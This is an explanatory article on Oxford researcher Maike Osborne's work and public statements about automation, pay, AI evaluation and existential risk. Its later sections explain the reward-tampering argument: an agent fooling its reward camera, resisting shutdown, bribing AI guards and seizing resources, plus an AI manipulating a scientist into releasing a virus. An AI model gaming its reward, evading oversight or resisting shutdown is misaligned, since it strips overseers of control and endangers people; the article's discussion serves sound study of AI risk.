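# Maike Osborne's public statements on AI risk, automation and regulation

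## Who Maike Osborne is, and what Mind Foundry does

Maike Osborne is Professor of Machine Learning at the University of Oxford and a co-founder of Mind Foundry, an Oxford company that sells artificial intelligence (AI) systems, now mainly to defence and security customers. Machine learning is the branch of AI in which programs learn patterns from data instead of following rules written in advance. Osborne, whose name appears as Michael Osborne in sources from before 2026, has worked in the field for about two decades. Since 2013 she has also argued publicly about how AI will affect jobs and pay, whether it could cause human extinction, and who should control it.

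### Research and posts

Most of Osborne's technical work is based on Bayesian inference, which starts from a stated degree of belief and revises it by the rules of probability as evidence arrives. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines a degree of belief as a number for how strongly someone believes a hypothesis. This means it can apply to a one-off question, with no long run of past cases to count.

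For example, her algorithms have enabled self-driving cars to detect when roadworks may have made their maps wrong. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the software starts with a 5% probability that a street has changed, and the sensors disagree with the map 80% of the time on changed streets and 10% of the time on unchanged ones. One disagreement raises the probability to about 30%, and a second, independent one raises it to about 77%.

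In an example with 1,000 streets, 50 have changed, and 40 of those produce a disagreement. Of the 950 unchanged streets, 95 also produce one. So 40 of the 135 disagreements, or about 30%, reflect a real change.

Such probabilities are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 30% of the streets the software rates at 30% should turn out to have changed. The method doesn't guarantee this. If the initial 5% was badly off, the 77% will be off too, and somebody has to compare the forecasts with real streets to find out.

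Maike Osborne's departmental page at the University of Oxford lists exoplanet search, finance, crystallography and the study of pigeon navigation among the fields in which she has used these methods. She has particular expertise in Bayesian optimisation, which suits problems where each trial is slow or expensive. The program keeps a probability estimate for untried settings, picks the setting most worth trying next, and revises its estimates after each result. She also works on probabilistic numerics, which treats a calculation as a kind of inference, so that an algorithm returns an estimate of its error along with the answer.

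Her work on the social effects of AI began with a 2013 study, with the economist Carl Frey, of how many US jobs are automatable, meaning that machines could technically do them, whether or not anyone has yet replaced the worker. She joined the Oxford Martin School, a research institute within the university, in January 2015 to lead research on technology and employment, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's page *Maike Osborne*. She and Robert Trager later launched the school's AI Governance Initiative, which studies regulatory and political responses to AI and which she co-directs. ELLIS Oxford's page *Maike Osborne* also lists her as director of a doctoral training centre for autonomous machines and systems.

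Osborne's newest project is the Bayesian Governance Lab at Oxford. She explains why she founded it in *Maike Osborne*, a page for the Future of Life Institute (a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology). She regards AI as an existential risk, meaning that humanity could die out or permanently lose control of its future, and she thinks that the ability to measure AI systems is falling behind the ability to build them. Evaluations test what an AI system can do or how it behaves, to help judge whether it is safe. In her view, too many serious decisions rely on single scores from fixed tests, with no account of how uncertain the scores are or when they stop being true.

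Osborne is most interested in recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors. If that happened, capabilities could grow faster than human overseers can react. She wants to know whether anyone could tell it was happening, how soon, and with what confidence.

These questions are familiar to someone with her background. Evaluators can't test everything a model might do, so they have to choose each test based on what they already believe and the resources it requires, much as in Bayesian optimisation. Models also change after testing, so evaluators have to notice when an earlier safety result no longer applies, just as the roadworks problem required noticing when an old description no longer fit.

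It is less certain that the tools will transfer. A car company can check its probabilities against thousands of streets. There is no comparable record of AI catastrophes, so it will be much harder to establish calibration for a forecast of extinction than for a forecast of next year's test scores.

Many safety evaluations look for misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals other than those its makers or users intended. Osborne gave evidence to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee on 25 January 2023. Mumby (2023) reports in *Professor Maike Osborne speaks on the governance of AI at Commons Committee* that she illustrated the problem with the story of a Parisian dog that earned a steak for rescuing a child from the Seine and then began pushing children in.

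### Mind Foundry

Osborne and Stephen Roberts, another Oxford professor of machine learning, founded Mind Foundry in 2016 to sell methods from their research group. The company started with £1.2 million from private investors, a university fund and the investment firm Oxford Sciences Innovation, according to Oxford University Innovation's *Machine learning spinout from Oxford University unlocks big data insights* (2016). BAE Systems, Rolls-Royce and Santos had already used its techniques. At the launch, Osborne pitched commercial uses, including real-time business recommendations, high-frequency trading and early warning of problems in industrial systems.

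In November 2022 Mind Foundry set up a joint research lab in Oxford with the Japanese insurer Aioi Nissay Dowa. The lab built on earlier work together that, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford spinout opens R&D lab to apply AI to global issues* (2023), had already improved safe driving and automation. It went on to develop algorithms that look for signs of cognitive decline in drivers, and a product that helps local governments inspect bridges. In an announcement reported in Insurance Edge's *Aioi Nissay Dowa Buys Consulting Division From Mind Foundry* (2025), the insurer credits the lab with cutting its UK claims costs by 2% and improving fraud detection there by 120%. These figures show that the systems were in use, but they are weak evidence of how well the systems work, because neither comes with a baseline.

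Mind Foundry has since narrowed its business considerably. In November 2025 its *Leadership Team* page listed separate general managers for consulting, infrastructure and defence. In December the insurer's lab agreed to buy the consulting division, including its contracts and intellectual property. By May 2026 the page no longer listed the consulting and infrastructure managers, and Al Bowman, the former head of defence, was chief commercial officer of the whole company.

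In August 2026 Mind Foundry's home page, titled *Machine Learning for Defence & National Security*, advertised two products. Sentry combines data from several sensors into a single picture of a battlefield. Nightingale speeds up the analysis of tones in sensor data and helps operators decide which possible threats to look at first.

Osborne was still chief science officer on 25 May 2026, the latest confirmed date, when Mind Foundry's *Leadership Team* page listed both her and Roberts under that title. The chief executive is Lindsay Chadwick, a lawyer, so Osborne does not run the business day to day.

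Older figures for Mind Foundry's size are unreliable because the company sold its consulting division. The University of Oxford's *Meeting the needs of society with AI*, a profile of Osborne written largely in 2023, gives a staff of 76. In October 2026, the *Mind Foundry* page on the jobs site Welcome to the Jungle gave only a range of 21 to 100 employees. It also listed total funding of $60.4 million, including $23.8 million from a single round in February 2023.

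Through all these changes, Mind Foundry's selling point has remained that people can see how its systems reach their conclusions. According to the university profile, Osborne is interested in uses of AI where the decisions matter for people. She thinks many approaches to AI are unfit for infrastructure because they can fail in too many ways and nobody can see why. An engineer who is told only that a bridge is sound can only accept or reject that conclusion. If the software also reports uncertainty about one pier, the engineer can send someone to look at it. The need for reasons is even clearer when an algorithm flags a driver for cognitive decline, because without them the driver has nothing to contest.

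The profile also describes Bayesian methods as more transparent and therefore safer. But a system can report its uncertainty accurately even if no one can follow its reasoning, and a Bayesian model with enough parameters is as hard to interpret as any other. On its home page, Mind Foundry promises models that "assess and relay their certainty" and also show how they reach decisions. The company is describing its own product, so a buyer would want to test each claim separately.

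The move into defence also changes who benefits from an explanation. Mind Foundry's *Artificial Intelligence for Defence* offers explanations tailored to individual users as a way of building trust. In defence, the user is a sonar operator or a commander. Such explanations may well prevent mistakes, but they do nothing for the people the sensors monitor, whereas an explanation given to a driver or a benefits claimant partly protects that person against the system's owner.

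### How the company bears on her statements

Through Mind Foundry, Osborne has ten years of experience with AI that customers depend on. That experience is most relevant to what she says about reliability, and about what goes wrong when a system can't report how uncertain its outputs are. It is less relevant to what she says about extinction, because that argument mostly concerns systems much more general than software that merges sensor readings. They include successors to today's large language models, the text-trained AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

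She could also gain from some of the rules she might favour. If a law required AI developers to explain their systems' decisions and state how certain those decisions are, Mind Foundry could claim to comply already, and its competitors would have to catch up. The company promises "protection from the risks associated with misaligned AI" on its home page, so a danger she warns about as an academic is also a small part of its marketing. How much she would gain depends on her stake in the company.

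This is a reason to check her arguments for transparency with some care, though probably not to discount them heavily. The research and the 2013 study both came before the company. Outsiders can examine for themselves her claim that AI evaluations are poor. The commercial benefit has probably shrunk too, since a general law on civil AI would help a defence supplier less than it would help a firm that worked with insurers and local authorities.

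Her stated worries about military AI even conflict with the company's interest. Mind Foundry benefits when armed forces buy more AI, but according to the university profile, she is concerned that AI could upset the balance that keeps the peace between states. She also retains a link to the insurance business through her seat on the advisory board of the lab that bought the consulting division.

### Her main public statements

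Osborne's own texts are the best evidence of her views because she chose the words. Where she has a co-author, as in the comment article *Flying blind into the AI age* (2026), by Osborne and Barez, the argument is shared and the wording may be a compromise.

Interviews and other quoted remarks are nearly as good, but somebody else picked the questions or the extracts, and people tend to leave out qualifications when they speak. A signature on an open letter shows that she backed its main demand, but not that she agreed with every reason in the text or would have worded the demand that way. University profiles are the weakest of these sources when exact wording matters, since they mostly paraphrase.

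| Date | Statement | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Study with Carl Frey on automatable jobs | Own text, with a co-author |
| January 2023 | Evidence to a House of Commons committee, in Mumby's report | Quoted remarks and paraphrase |
| 2023 | Open letters on the pace of AI development | Signature |
| About 2023 | *Jimmy's Jobs of the Future*, a podcast, on AI and the workforce | Interview |
| About 2023, updated 2026 | Profile by the University of Oxford on her work and her worries about AI | University profile, with some quotations |
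| December 2025 | Comment on the sale of the consulting division, in Insurance Edge | Quoted remarks, from a company announcement |
| Undated, online by August 2026 | Page by Osborne for the Future of Life Institute on existential risk and evaluation | Own text |
| 21 September 2026 | Article by Osborne and Barez on better tools for measuring AI safety | Own text, with a co-author |

The university profile gives the 2013 study's headline finding as 47% of work that might be automatable. Exeter College, the Oxford college where Osborne is a fellow, gives the figure as 47% of US jobs on its page *Professor Maike Osborne*. A reader who saw only the university's paraphrase could easily mistake an estimate about occupations in one country for a forecast about work everywhere.

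## How far AI will replace workers or lower their pay

The 2013 study's estimate that 47% of US jobs are automatable has no firm timeline and isn't a forecast of unemployment. More recently, Osborne has worried that AI will lower people's pay while leaving most of them in work. Her evidence comes mainly from the Industrial Revolution and from taxi drivers.

### Where the 47% comes from

For *The Future of Employment* (2013), Frey and Osborne started with a database built for the US Department of Labor that rates occupations on the skills and abilities they require. They merged some entries to match official employment statistics and dropped occupations without data. The remaining 702 occupations covered 138.44 million US jobs in 2010, about 97% of the total.

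They and a group of machine learning researchers then labelled 70 of the occupations by hand, choosing ones they felt sure about. They read each job description and asked whether state-of-the-art equipment could do the work, assuming plenty of data was available. They gave an occupation a 1 if they thought every task in it could be automated, and a 0 otherwise. The 37 occupations that got a 1 included cashiers, taxi drivers and accountants, and the 33 that got a 0 included surgeons, clergy and waiters.

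To extend these labels to the other 632 occupations, they settled on three things that make a job hard to automate and picked nine ratings from the database to represent them. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and cramped working conditions represented perceiving and handling objects in untidy surroundings. Originality and knowledge of the fine arts represented creativity. Social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others represented social intelligence.

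For the rest, they used a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones. It gives each occupation a score, f, assuming that occupations with similar ratings should have similar scores. It then turns the score into a probability with the formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−f)). A score of 0 gives 50%, 0.85 gives about 70%, and 2 gives about 88%.

Frey and Osborne checked the classifier by training it on half of the 70 labelled occupations and testing it on the other half, over 100 random splits. Given one occupation labelled 1 and one labelled 0, it ranked the one labelled 1 higher about 89% of the time. A simpler linear model managed about 83%. This is good evidence that the labels followed a consistent pattern but no evidence that they were correct, because a classifier trained on a mistaken view of accountants will reproduce the mistake.

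The final version gave a probability to all 702 occupations, including the 70 that experts had labelled. Its probabilities for waiters and surveyors contradicted the experts' labels.

| Occupation | Hand label | Probability in 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Data entry keyers | Automatable | 0.99 |
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | None | 0.98 |
| Waiters and waitresses | Not automatable | 0.94 |
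| Taxi drivers and chauffeurs | Automatable | 0.89 |
| Surveyors | Automatable | 0.38 |
| Travel agents | None | 0.099 |
| Mathematicians | None | 0.047 |
| Software developers, applications | None | 0.042 |

The last step was to add up the workers. Occupations with a probability above 0.7 held 47% of US employment, those below 0.3 held 33%, and those in between held 19%. The shares don't add up to 100% because of rounding. The 47% includes every worker in the occupations above 0.7 and none from the other occupations.

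The result therefore depends heavily on the cut-off. The economists Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, repeated the calculation with slightly different employment data and got 48% at a cut-off of 0.7, 64% at 0.5 and 31% at 0.9. Nothing in the method favours 0.7 over nearby values, so "somewhere between a third and two thirds" would be a fairer summary than 47%.

They also found that occupations needing more dexterity tended to get higher probabilities of automation, although dexterity was supposed to be one of the obstacles. They suspect that the hand labels caused this, and they doubt that the experts knew some of the jobs well. Accountants, for instance, were labelled fully automatable, even though they interview staff and advise on financial systems.

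### How an estimate became a forecast

Frey and Osborne wrote in 2013 that they were not trying to estimate how many jobs would actually disappear. That number would depend on wages, the price of equipment, regulation and public resistance, all of which they left out. They also ignored new jobs that the technology might create.

Many readers took the number as a forecast of mass unemployment anyway. Osborne and Frey replied in *Automation and the future of work* (2018) that the study "wasn't even a prediction" and had no timeline. They compared it with an estimate someone might have made in 1900, when over 40% of the US workforce was in agriculture. Machines eventually did most of that work, and the share is now below 2%, but the farm workers' descendants found other jobs.

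This defence is mostly fair, though the original wording contributed to some of the confusion. Frey and Osborne had suggested "perhaps a decade or two" for the jobs at risk, and had described their probabilities as a rough timeline. Ten years later, Osborne's own institute, the Oxford Martin School, still wrote in *Generative AI can potentially disrupt labour markets* that the pair had "predicted" that almost half of jobs were at risk.

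If the probabilities track automation, they should help explain which occupations grow and which shrink. Coelli and Borland tested this on US employment from 2013 to 2018. Employment grew by about 7.4% in the high-risk occupations and about 10.9% in the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The full set of probabilities predicted employment growth better, but most of its predictive power disappeared once they controlled for an older distinction between routine and non-routine work. One high-risk occupation, personal care aides, nearly doubled to over two million workers. The test covered only five years, while the claim was about one or two decades, and the period ended well before ChatGPT was released.

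### The case for 9%

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, argued that the 2013 study wrongly assumed that everyone with the same job title does the same work. They used an international survey in which workers report the tasks they do at work, and assigned Frey and Osborne's automation probabilities to the US respondents. The survey recorded only broad occupational groups, so each worker initially matched several probabilities. An algorithm then gradually gave more weight to the probabilities that best fitted that worker's answers.

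The resulting model predicted how automatable each person's job was from their tasks and details such as education, income and sex. Only 9% of US workers reached the 70% mark. The average across 21 countries was also 9%, with a range from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria.

The two methods treat bookkeeping clerks differently. In 2013 the occupation's 0.98 probability of automation came from a classifier using nine ratings, not from a hand label, and every bookkeeping clerk in America was counted in the 47%. Arntz and colleagues replied that, in another survey, only 24% of these clerks did their jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. In their model, a clerk who enters invoices alone would tend to score higher than one who spends the morning asking colleagues for receipts, and only clerks whose own scores reach 70% count as high risk.

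The 24% isn't an estimate of how many bookkeepers are automatable. The main survey can't provide one, because its occupational groups are too broad.

It's also unclear how much the contact protects workers. A clerk may chase receipts only because they arrive on paper, and if the firm switches to electronic invoices, the conversations will disappear along with the typing. Osborne and Frey used tractors to make this point. Farm labourers in 1900 did somewhat different work depending on soil and weather, but nearly all of them in the developed world ended up with a tractor.

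They also objected to the use of personal characteristics. Under this approach, a female taxi driver with a PhD counts as safer from self-driving cars than a man who has driven a taxi for decades. Arntz and colleagues could answer that education and income are indirect evidence of tasks the survey didn't cover, but that is harder to argue for sex.

A simpler explanation for much of the gap between 47% and 9% is that the survey puts workers into broad occupational groups. If half the workers in a group have an automation probability of 0.95 and half have 0.25, and the survey can't tell them apart, the model will give them all about 0.6, and none will count as high risk. Coelli and Borland, who are critical of the 47% estimate, think this averaging within 39 broad groups accounts for most of the difference, and that variation between workers in the same occupation accounts for little.

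So the 9% is probably too low as a measure of what machines could do. It also isn't independent evidence, because Arntz and colleagues started from the 2013 probabilities. If the experts misjudged the technology, the error affects both numbers.

### What the reappraisal changed

The experts misjudged it in places. Ten years later, in *Generative AI and the Future of Work* (finished in 2023), Frey and Osborne re-examined the three obstacles in light of large language models.

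They changed their view most on social intelligence. In 2013 they had thought that even text conversation was too hard for machines. Their new rule of thumb was that if a task can be done remotely, it can potentially be automated. They expected travel agents, telemarketers and call centre operators to vanish, although travel agents had scored only 0.099 for automation risk in the original study. They changed their view less on creativity, where they thought AI could recombine existing ideas but not make conceptual leaps. They thought unstructured physical work remained fairly safe, especially where mistakes could kill someone.

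They also attacked judging a job by the fraction of its tasks that machines can do. Lamplighters, for example, lost their jobs even though nobody built a robot to carry a ladder and climb lampposts. Electric lamps with individual switches first made the work so easy that children could do it on the way to school. Then engineers moved the controls to substations, and demand for lamplighters collapsed.

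They compared generative AI to early electric streetlights, which workers still had to switch on one by one. They thought automating work fully, as substations later did for streetlights, would need new breakthroughs, because training data was running short and the models still made things up. They even suggested that the current approach might not produce models much better than those of the day.

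That last judgement has not held up well. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem in analysis open since 1991, as OpenAI described in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. In 2013 Frey and Osborne had given mathematicians a score of 0.047 because their work needed so much creativity. But they made an exception for major breakthroughs, so whether they were strictly wrong depends on whether the newer ways of training models to reason count as one. Either way, the judgement was poor guidance for someone choosing a career in 2023.

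The original study was also wrong about which workers would come under pressure first. It found that low-paid workers with less education were the most exposed, but by 2023 Osborne and her co-author, Carl Benedikt Frey, were writing about Hollywood screenwriters on strike.

### Lower pay as the greater worry

The reappraisal also contains the fullest version of Osborne's argument about pay. When a tool lets a novice do competent work, more people can compete for the same jobs, so skilled workers keep their jobs but lose some of the extra pay they used to earn. Frey and Osborne cited experiments in which software developers with an AI assistant finished a task 56% faster, and customer service agents became 14% more productive, with the largest gains going to the less experienced.

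Pay needn't fall if customers buy enough of the cheaper product. Suppose the price of an article halves. If readers buy twice as many, total spending stays the same. If they buy only 20% more, spending falls to 60% of what it was, and more writers now share it. Frey and Osborne expected something like the second case for creative work, because people have limited time to read or watch.

In her University of Oxford profile, Osborne says she is concerned about the "immiseration of workers" through lost income, and not necessarily about wide-scale unemployment. One of the two precedents she gives is better than the other.

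Osborne's first example is the Industrial Revolution. In Computer Weekly's *AI interview*, she says it brought English workers no wage gains for "something like 60 years". She defends the Luddites, who began breaking machines in 1811, as people facing real threats to their livelihoods, and uses their story to argue for political control of technology.

Economic historians disagree about the 60 years, but Osborne presents the pessimistic view as settled. She and Frey acknowledged the disagreement in a footnote to their 2013 study. Robert Allen found that real wages stagnated over the first half of the nineteenth century while output per worker grew, which is close to her version. Charles Feinstein estimated that working-class living standards improved by less than 15% between 1770 and 1870. But Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson found that real wages nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850,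 and Gregory Clark found that wages rose faster than GDP per person from 1760 to 1860.

Her argument can hold without it. Average wages reveal little about the people whose skills the machines replaced. A skilled textile worker could be ruined in a decade when unskilled factory hands were doing better, so the Luddites had good reason to object under any of these estimates.

Her second precedent is better measured. Uber reached different US cities at different times, so Berger, Chen and Frey (2018), in *Drivers of disruption?*, compared the change in taxi drivers' earnings where it had arrived with the change where it had not. They estimated that earnings for drivers in conventional taxi services fell by about 10% relative to those in cities without Uber.

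Berger, Chen and Frey also compared taxi drivers with bus, tractor and truck drivers, whom Uber did not affect, and got the same result. They found that Uber had no significant effect on how much taxi drivers worked. In an earlier version of the study, they found that the number of self-employed drivers rose by almost 50% and no jobs were lost (Oxford Martin School, 2017). This is the pattern Osborne has in mind, in which satellite navigation made knowing the streets less valuable and newcomers entered the trade.

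The 10% loss is relative to other places and doesn't count what the newcomers gained. The larger problem is that Uber still needed drivers. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week in November 2026. The 2013 study labelled taxi drivers automatable, which now looks right, although California has barred the cars from freeways.

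### Employment, pay and output in 2025 and 2026

AI can now do a good deal of paid work from start to finish. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects and measured how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

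The 41.3% success rate does not mean that 41.3% of freelancers would be out of work. Each project comes with a finished brief, but in most jobs somebody has to find out what the client wants and take the blame if it goes wrong. Failures that are hard to spot are also expensive, because a client who hands over 100 projects will get about 41 good ones and need someone competent to check all 100.

In software, large gains on individual tasks can lead to much smaller gains in what reaches customers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) covers 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share later reversed didn't rise. But Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan described in *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026), found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% and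 software releases by only 30%. Downloads didn't rise to match. If users don't want more software, an employer could respond to the extra productivity by hiring fewer developers or paying them less.

The clearest warning about employment concerns young people. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used US payroll records to show that, since late 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. Employment among older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. The effect was mainly on employment and hardly at all on pay, which is the reverse of what Osborne expects.

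Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, found neither job losses nor lower pay. They linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records, and ruled out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 1%. Denmark is a small country with strong unions. Their data stop in 2024, when the tools were mostly chatbots, and neither study covers the agents of 2026.

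So far there is little sign of the general fall in pay that Osborne fears, and no sign of mass unemployment caused by AI. Her argument may still be right about the kind of worker she bases it on. Employers rarely cut the wages of existing staff, so a firm that needs less labour will usually stop hiring first, and the people who lose out are those who would have got the jobs. Taxi drivers and freelancers lack this protection because they compete for every fare or project. The Remote Labor Index consists entirely of freelance work, so if Osborne is right, freelance rates should fall first.

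## Whether AI could threaten human survival, and the letters Osborne signed

Osborne has to make her argument about human survival in advance, because nobody could respond after extinction the way governments can respond after pay starts to fall. Her argument is therefore mostly about systems that nobody has built yet. In interviews she argues by comparison with corporations. In a 2022 paper, she and two co-authors argued more formally about AI that learns from rewards.

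### Harm without malice

Osborne thinks AI could do great harm without any wish to hurt people. She told Computer Weekly in 2023 that a capable system could do such harm if its goals were "even slightly misaligned" with human ones.

She compares such a system to a corporation. Both can handle far more information than one person, and a corporation "tends to be quite ruthless" in pursuing a narrow goal, such as returns to shareholders, at the expense of other things people value. Her example is Volkswagen. In 2015 US authorities found that the company had put software in its diesel cars to get them through regulatory tests. She asks how much more harm an AI might do if its abilities were comparable to, or better than, those of people working together.

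The comparison with Volkswagen works well up to a point. Regulators wanted cleaner air but could only check test results, so Volkswagen made cars that passed the test without being as clean on the road. An AI that learns from a measurable stand-in for what people want could do the same. But Volkswagen needed engineers to write the software and customers to buy the cars, and it got caught. Osborne's argument about extinction requires an AI that can either do without human cooperation or obtain it by manipulation.

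Osborne's example of manipulation is an AI that helps a laboratory study which viruses could cause a pandemic. It might conclude that the only real test of its work is outside the lab, and talk a member of staff into releasing a virus. She points out that AI had already convinced some people that it was sentient. Persuading a scientist to start a pandemic is much harder, but the AI would need to persuade only one person and could lie about the purpose.

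Her worry that AI could upset the peace between states applies most obviously to nuclear deterrence, which depends on each government believing that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike. If AI made hidden weapons easier to find, or gave commanders a false warning when they had only minutes to decide, a war could start even if the AI were aligned and people still controlled every launch.

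In early 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, Osborne also told Computer Weekly that AI was "very far" from human-level intelligence. That view is a poor guide to late 2026, given what AI models can now do in mathematics and freelance work. Her added prediction that the models would probably keep exceeding expectations has held up better.

### Why an agent might seize its own reward

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that things could go wrong even if people gave the right reward every time, whereas the interview makes misalignment sound like a mistake in the goal. Michael Cohen, the lead author, was then Osborne's doctoral student.

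The paper is mainly about reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent takes actions and receives numerical rewards. The agent learns how its actions affect the rewards and picks the actions that should bring the most reward over time.

Cohen and Hutter use an imaginary box to explain the problem in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article in The Conversation. The box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is, and the number is always right. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent could explain its past rewards as matching either the number on the box or the number the camera sees. The two numbers have always been equal, so its past experience doesn't favour either explanation.

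The agent can find out by putting a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. The reward will match the number on the paper. From then on, the agent works to make the camera record a 1 and has no reason to improve the world.

A Bayesian calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose the agent starts out 99% sure of the box explanation. After a million ordinary readings it is still 99% sure, because both explanations predicted every reading. Then it holds up a 1 while the box shows 0.6, and it receives a reward of 1. If the box explanation allowed a 1 in 10,000 chance of a glitch producing that reward, the probability of the box explanation falls from 99% to about 1% after this single test.

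Whether the agent would run the test depends on how far ahead it plans. Suppose honest work yields a reward of 0.6 a day and control of the camera would yield 1. A 1% chance that the camera explanation is right then adds 0.01 × 0.4, or 0.004 a day, to the expected reward from running the test. If the test uses up a full day's reward, the agent comes out ahead only if it plans for more than 150 days. An agent that counts only the next five days would not run it.

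This cheating becomes dangerous because people who noticed it would take the paper away or switch the agent off, and an agent with long-term plans would have reason to prevent that. More protection would always slightly reduce the risk to its reward, even if the only remaining threat were an asteroid, so the agent would always have a use for more energy. Cohen and Hutter conclude that humans would have to compete with the agent for all the usable energy on Earth, and would lose.

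That blunt version comes from an article Osborne didn't co-write. The University of Oxford's summary, *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, describes the paper as a study of "AI that does not yet exist" whose conclusions depend on several assumptions.

### What the argument assumes

In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen goes through six assumptions and discusses with the hosts where they might fail.

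| Assumption about the agent | Where it could fail |
|---|---|
| It can think of possible sources of its reward at least as well as people can | Narrow tasks that a fixed routine can handle |
| It plans rationally and sees the value of testing its ideas | Agents that someone has deliberately designed not to, as Cohen has done |
| It isn't overwhelmingly sure of the explanation its makers intended | A chess program, for which "I get reward for winning" is by far the simplest theory |
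| Tests cost it little | Agents that care only about the next few rewards |
| Some course of action open to it would give it lasting control | Agents with few possible actions, or a world that is too hard to take over |
| It beats less capable opponents whenever winning is possible | Other advanced AIs that side with humans |

The third assumption matters a great deal. If the agent in the example above thought the intended explanation was a billion times more likely than the other, the test would be worthwhile only if the agent cared about more than four million years of rewards.

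Designing an agent to break any one of these assumptions is therefore a possible safeguard. Cohen and colleagues discuss several such designs, including agents with short horizons and agents that imitate people, but they have concerns about all of them. Short horizons also have a commercial drawback, because companies want agents that can run long projects.

Cohen is sceptical of using other AIs as guards, because an advanced agent could offer to secure the guards' rewards as well as its own, and they would have no reason to refuse. This is convincing if the guards seek reward in the same way, but the bribe might have no value to guards designed so that one of the first four assumptions did not hold.

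The AI researcher Alex Turner objects, more basically, that training an agent on reward needn't make it want reward. *Reward is not the optimization target* defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that would reliably choose getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. An agent rewarded for eating pizza would qualify if it reliably chose the reward over the pizza. In the common training methods Turner has in mind, the training software uses reward to adjust the agent after it acts, and the agent may never form any idea of reward. One of the podcast's hosts compares this to dog breeding. Breeding from the best sheepdogs may produce dogs that love herding, but the dogs won't know that anyone is selecting them.

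Cohen replies with the example of an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another. It can't know in advance what counts as success, so it has to treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence about its goal, and it can tamper with whatever it observes. He also doubts that an agent could collect far more reward than any human without trying to.

His reply is convincing for agents that have to discover their goals from feedback as they work. It is weaker for a system that leaves training with settled habits and then takes its tasks from written instructions, which better describes most agents built on large language models. For those agents, the paper identifies a possible outcome but gives less reason to expect it. Cohen thought it possible, though not particularly likely, that sufficiently advanced agents were another 80 years away.

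### The two statements of 2023

Osborne is among the prominent signatories of *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the Future of Life Institute's open letter of 22 March 2023. The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It had 27,565 signatures by 5 May.

The signatories wanted a public pause that outsiders could verify, and they wanted governments to impose one if the labs wouldn't agree. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules strict enough that any system following them would be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories did not want to halt AI development in general. The letter cites the 2022 reward paper as part of its evidence that AI could pose profound risks.

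No major lab announced a pause. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, pointed out in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what the letter counted as "more powerful than GPT4". A lab could therefore have argued that its next model was exempt. The six months also look optimistic, because Osborne still thought in 2026 that tools for measuring AI safety were inadequate, and nobody could have shown that a system was safe beyond reasonable doubt without much better ones.

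At least 13 Oxford academics signed the letter calling for a six-month pause, according to Cherwell's *Oxford professors join Musk and Wozniak in call for six month pause*. Osborne told the student newspaper that the threats from under-regulated AI included "targeted propaganda, misinformation and crime". None of these threats requires an AI that seizes power, so someone who rejected the argument about extinction could still have signed for the reasons she gave.

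The second statement was a single sentence only about extinction. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), dated 30 May, the signatories say that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a "global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed. The statement was easier for them to sign than the pause letter because it didn't ask them to stop doing anything.

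Osborne isn't among the notable signatories in the press release for the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, or among the leading names on the statement itself. Both lists are partial, so she may have signed it. She clearly agrees with its main point, since she calls AI an existential risk on her page for the Future of Life Institute.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

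The pause letter also cites a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots". Four of the researchers who wrote it, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Mitchell, objected to the letter. They agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarks to identify AI-generated media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed those recommendations, as Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reported.

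The *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), says the harms of AI are "real and present" and result from what people and corporations do with automated systems. It calls on regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

In Cherwell's report, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan accepted that some long-term concerns were valid, but thought people had repeatedly used them to divert attention from present harms. He also expected that exaggerating them would lead companies to lock down their models even more. If he was right, the letter could have made it harder for outsiders to find faults that were already hurting people.

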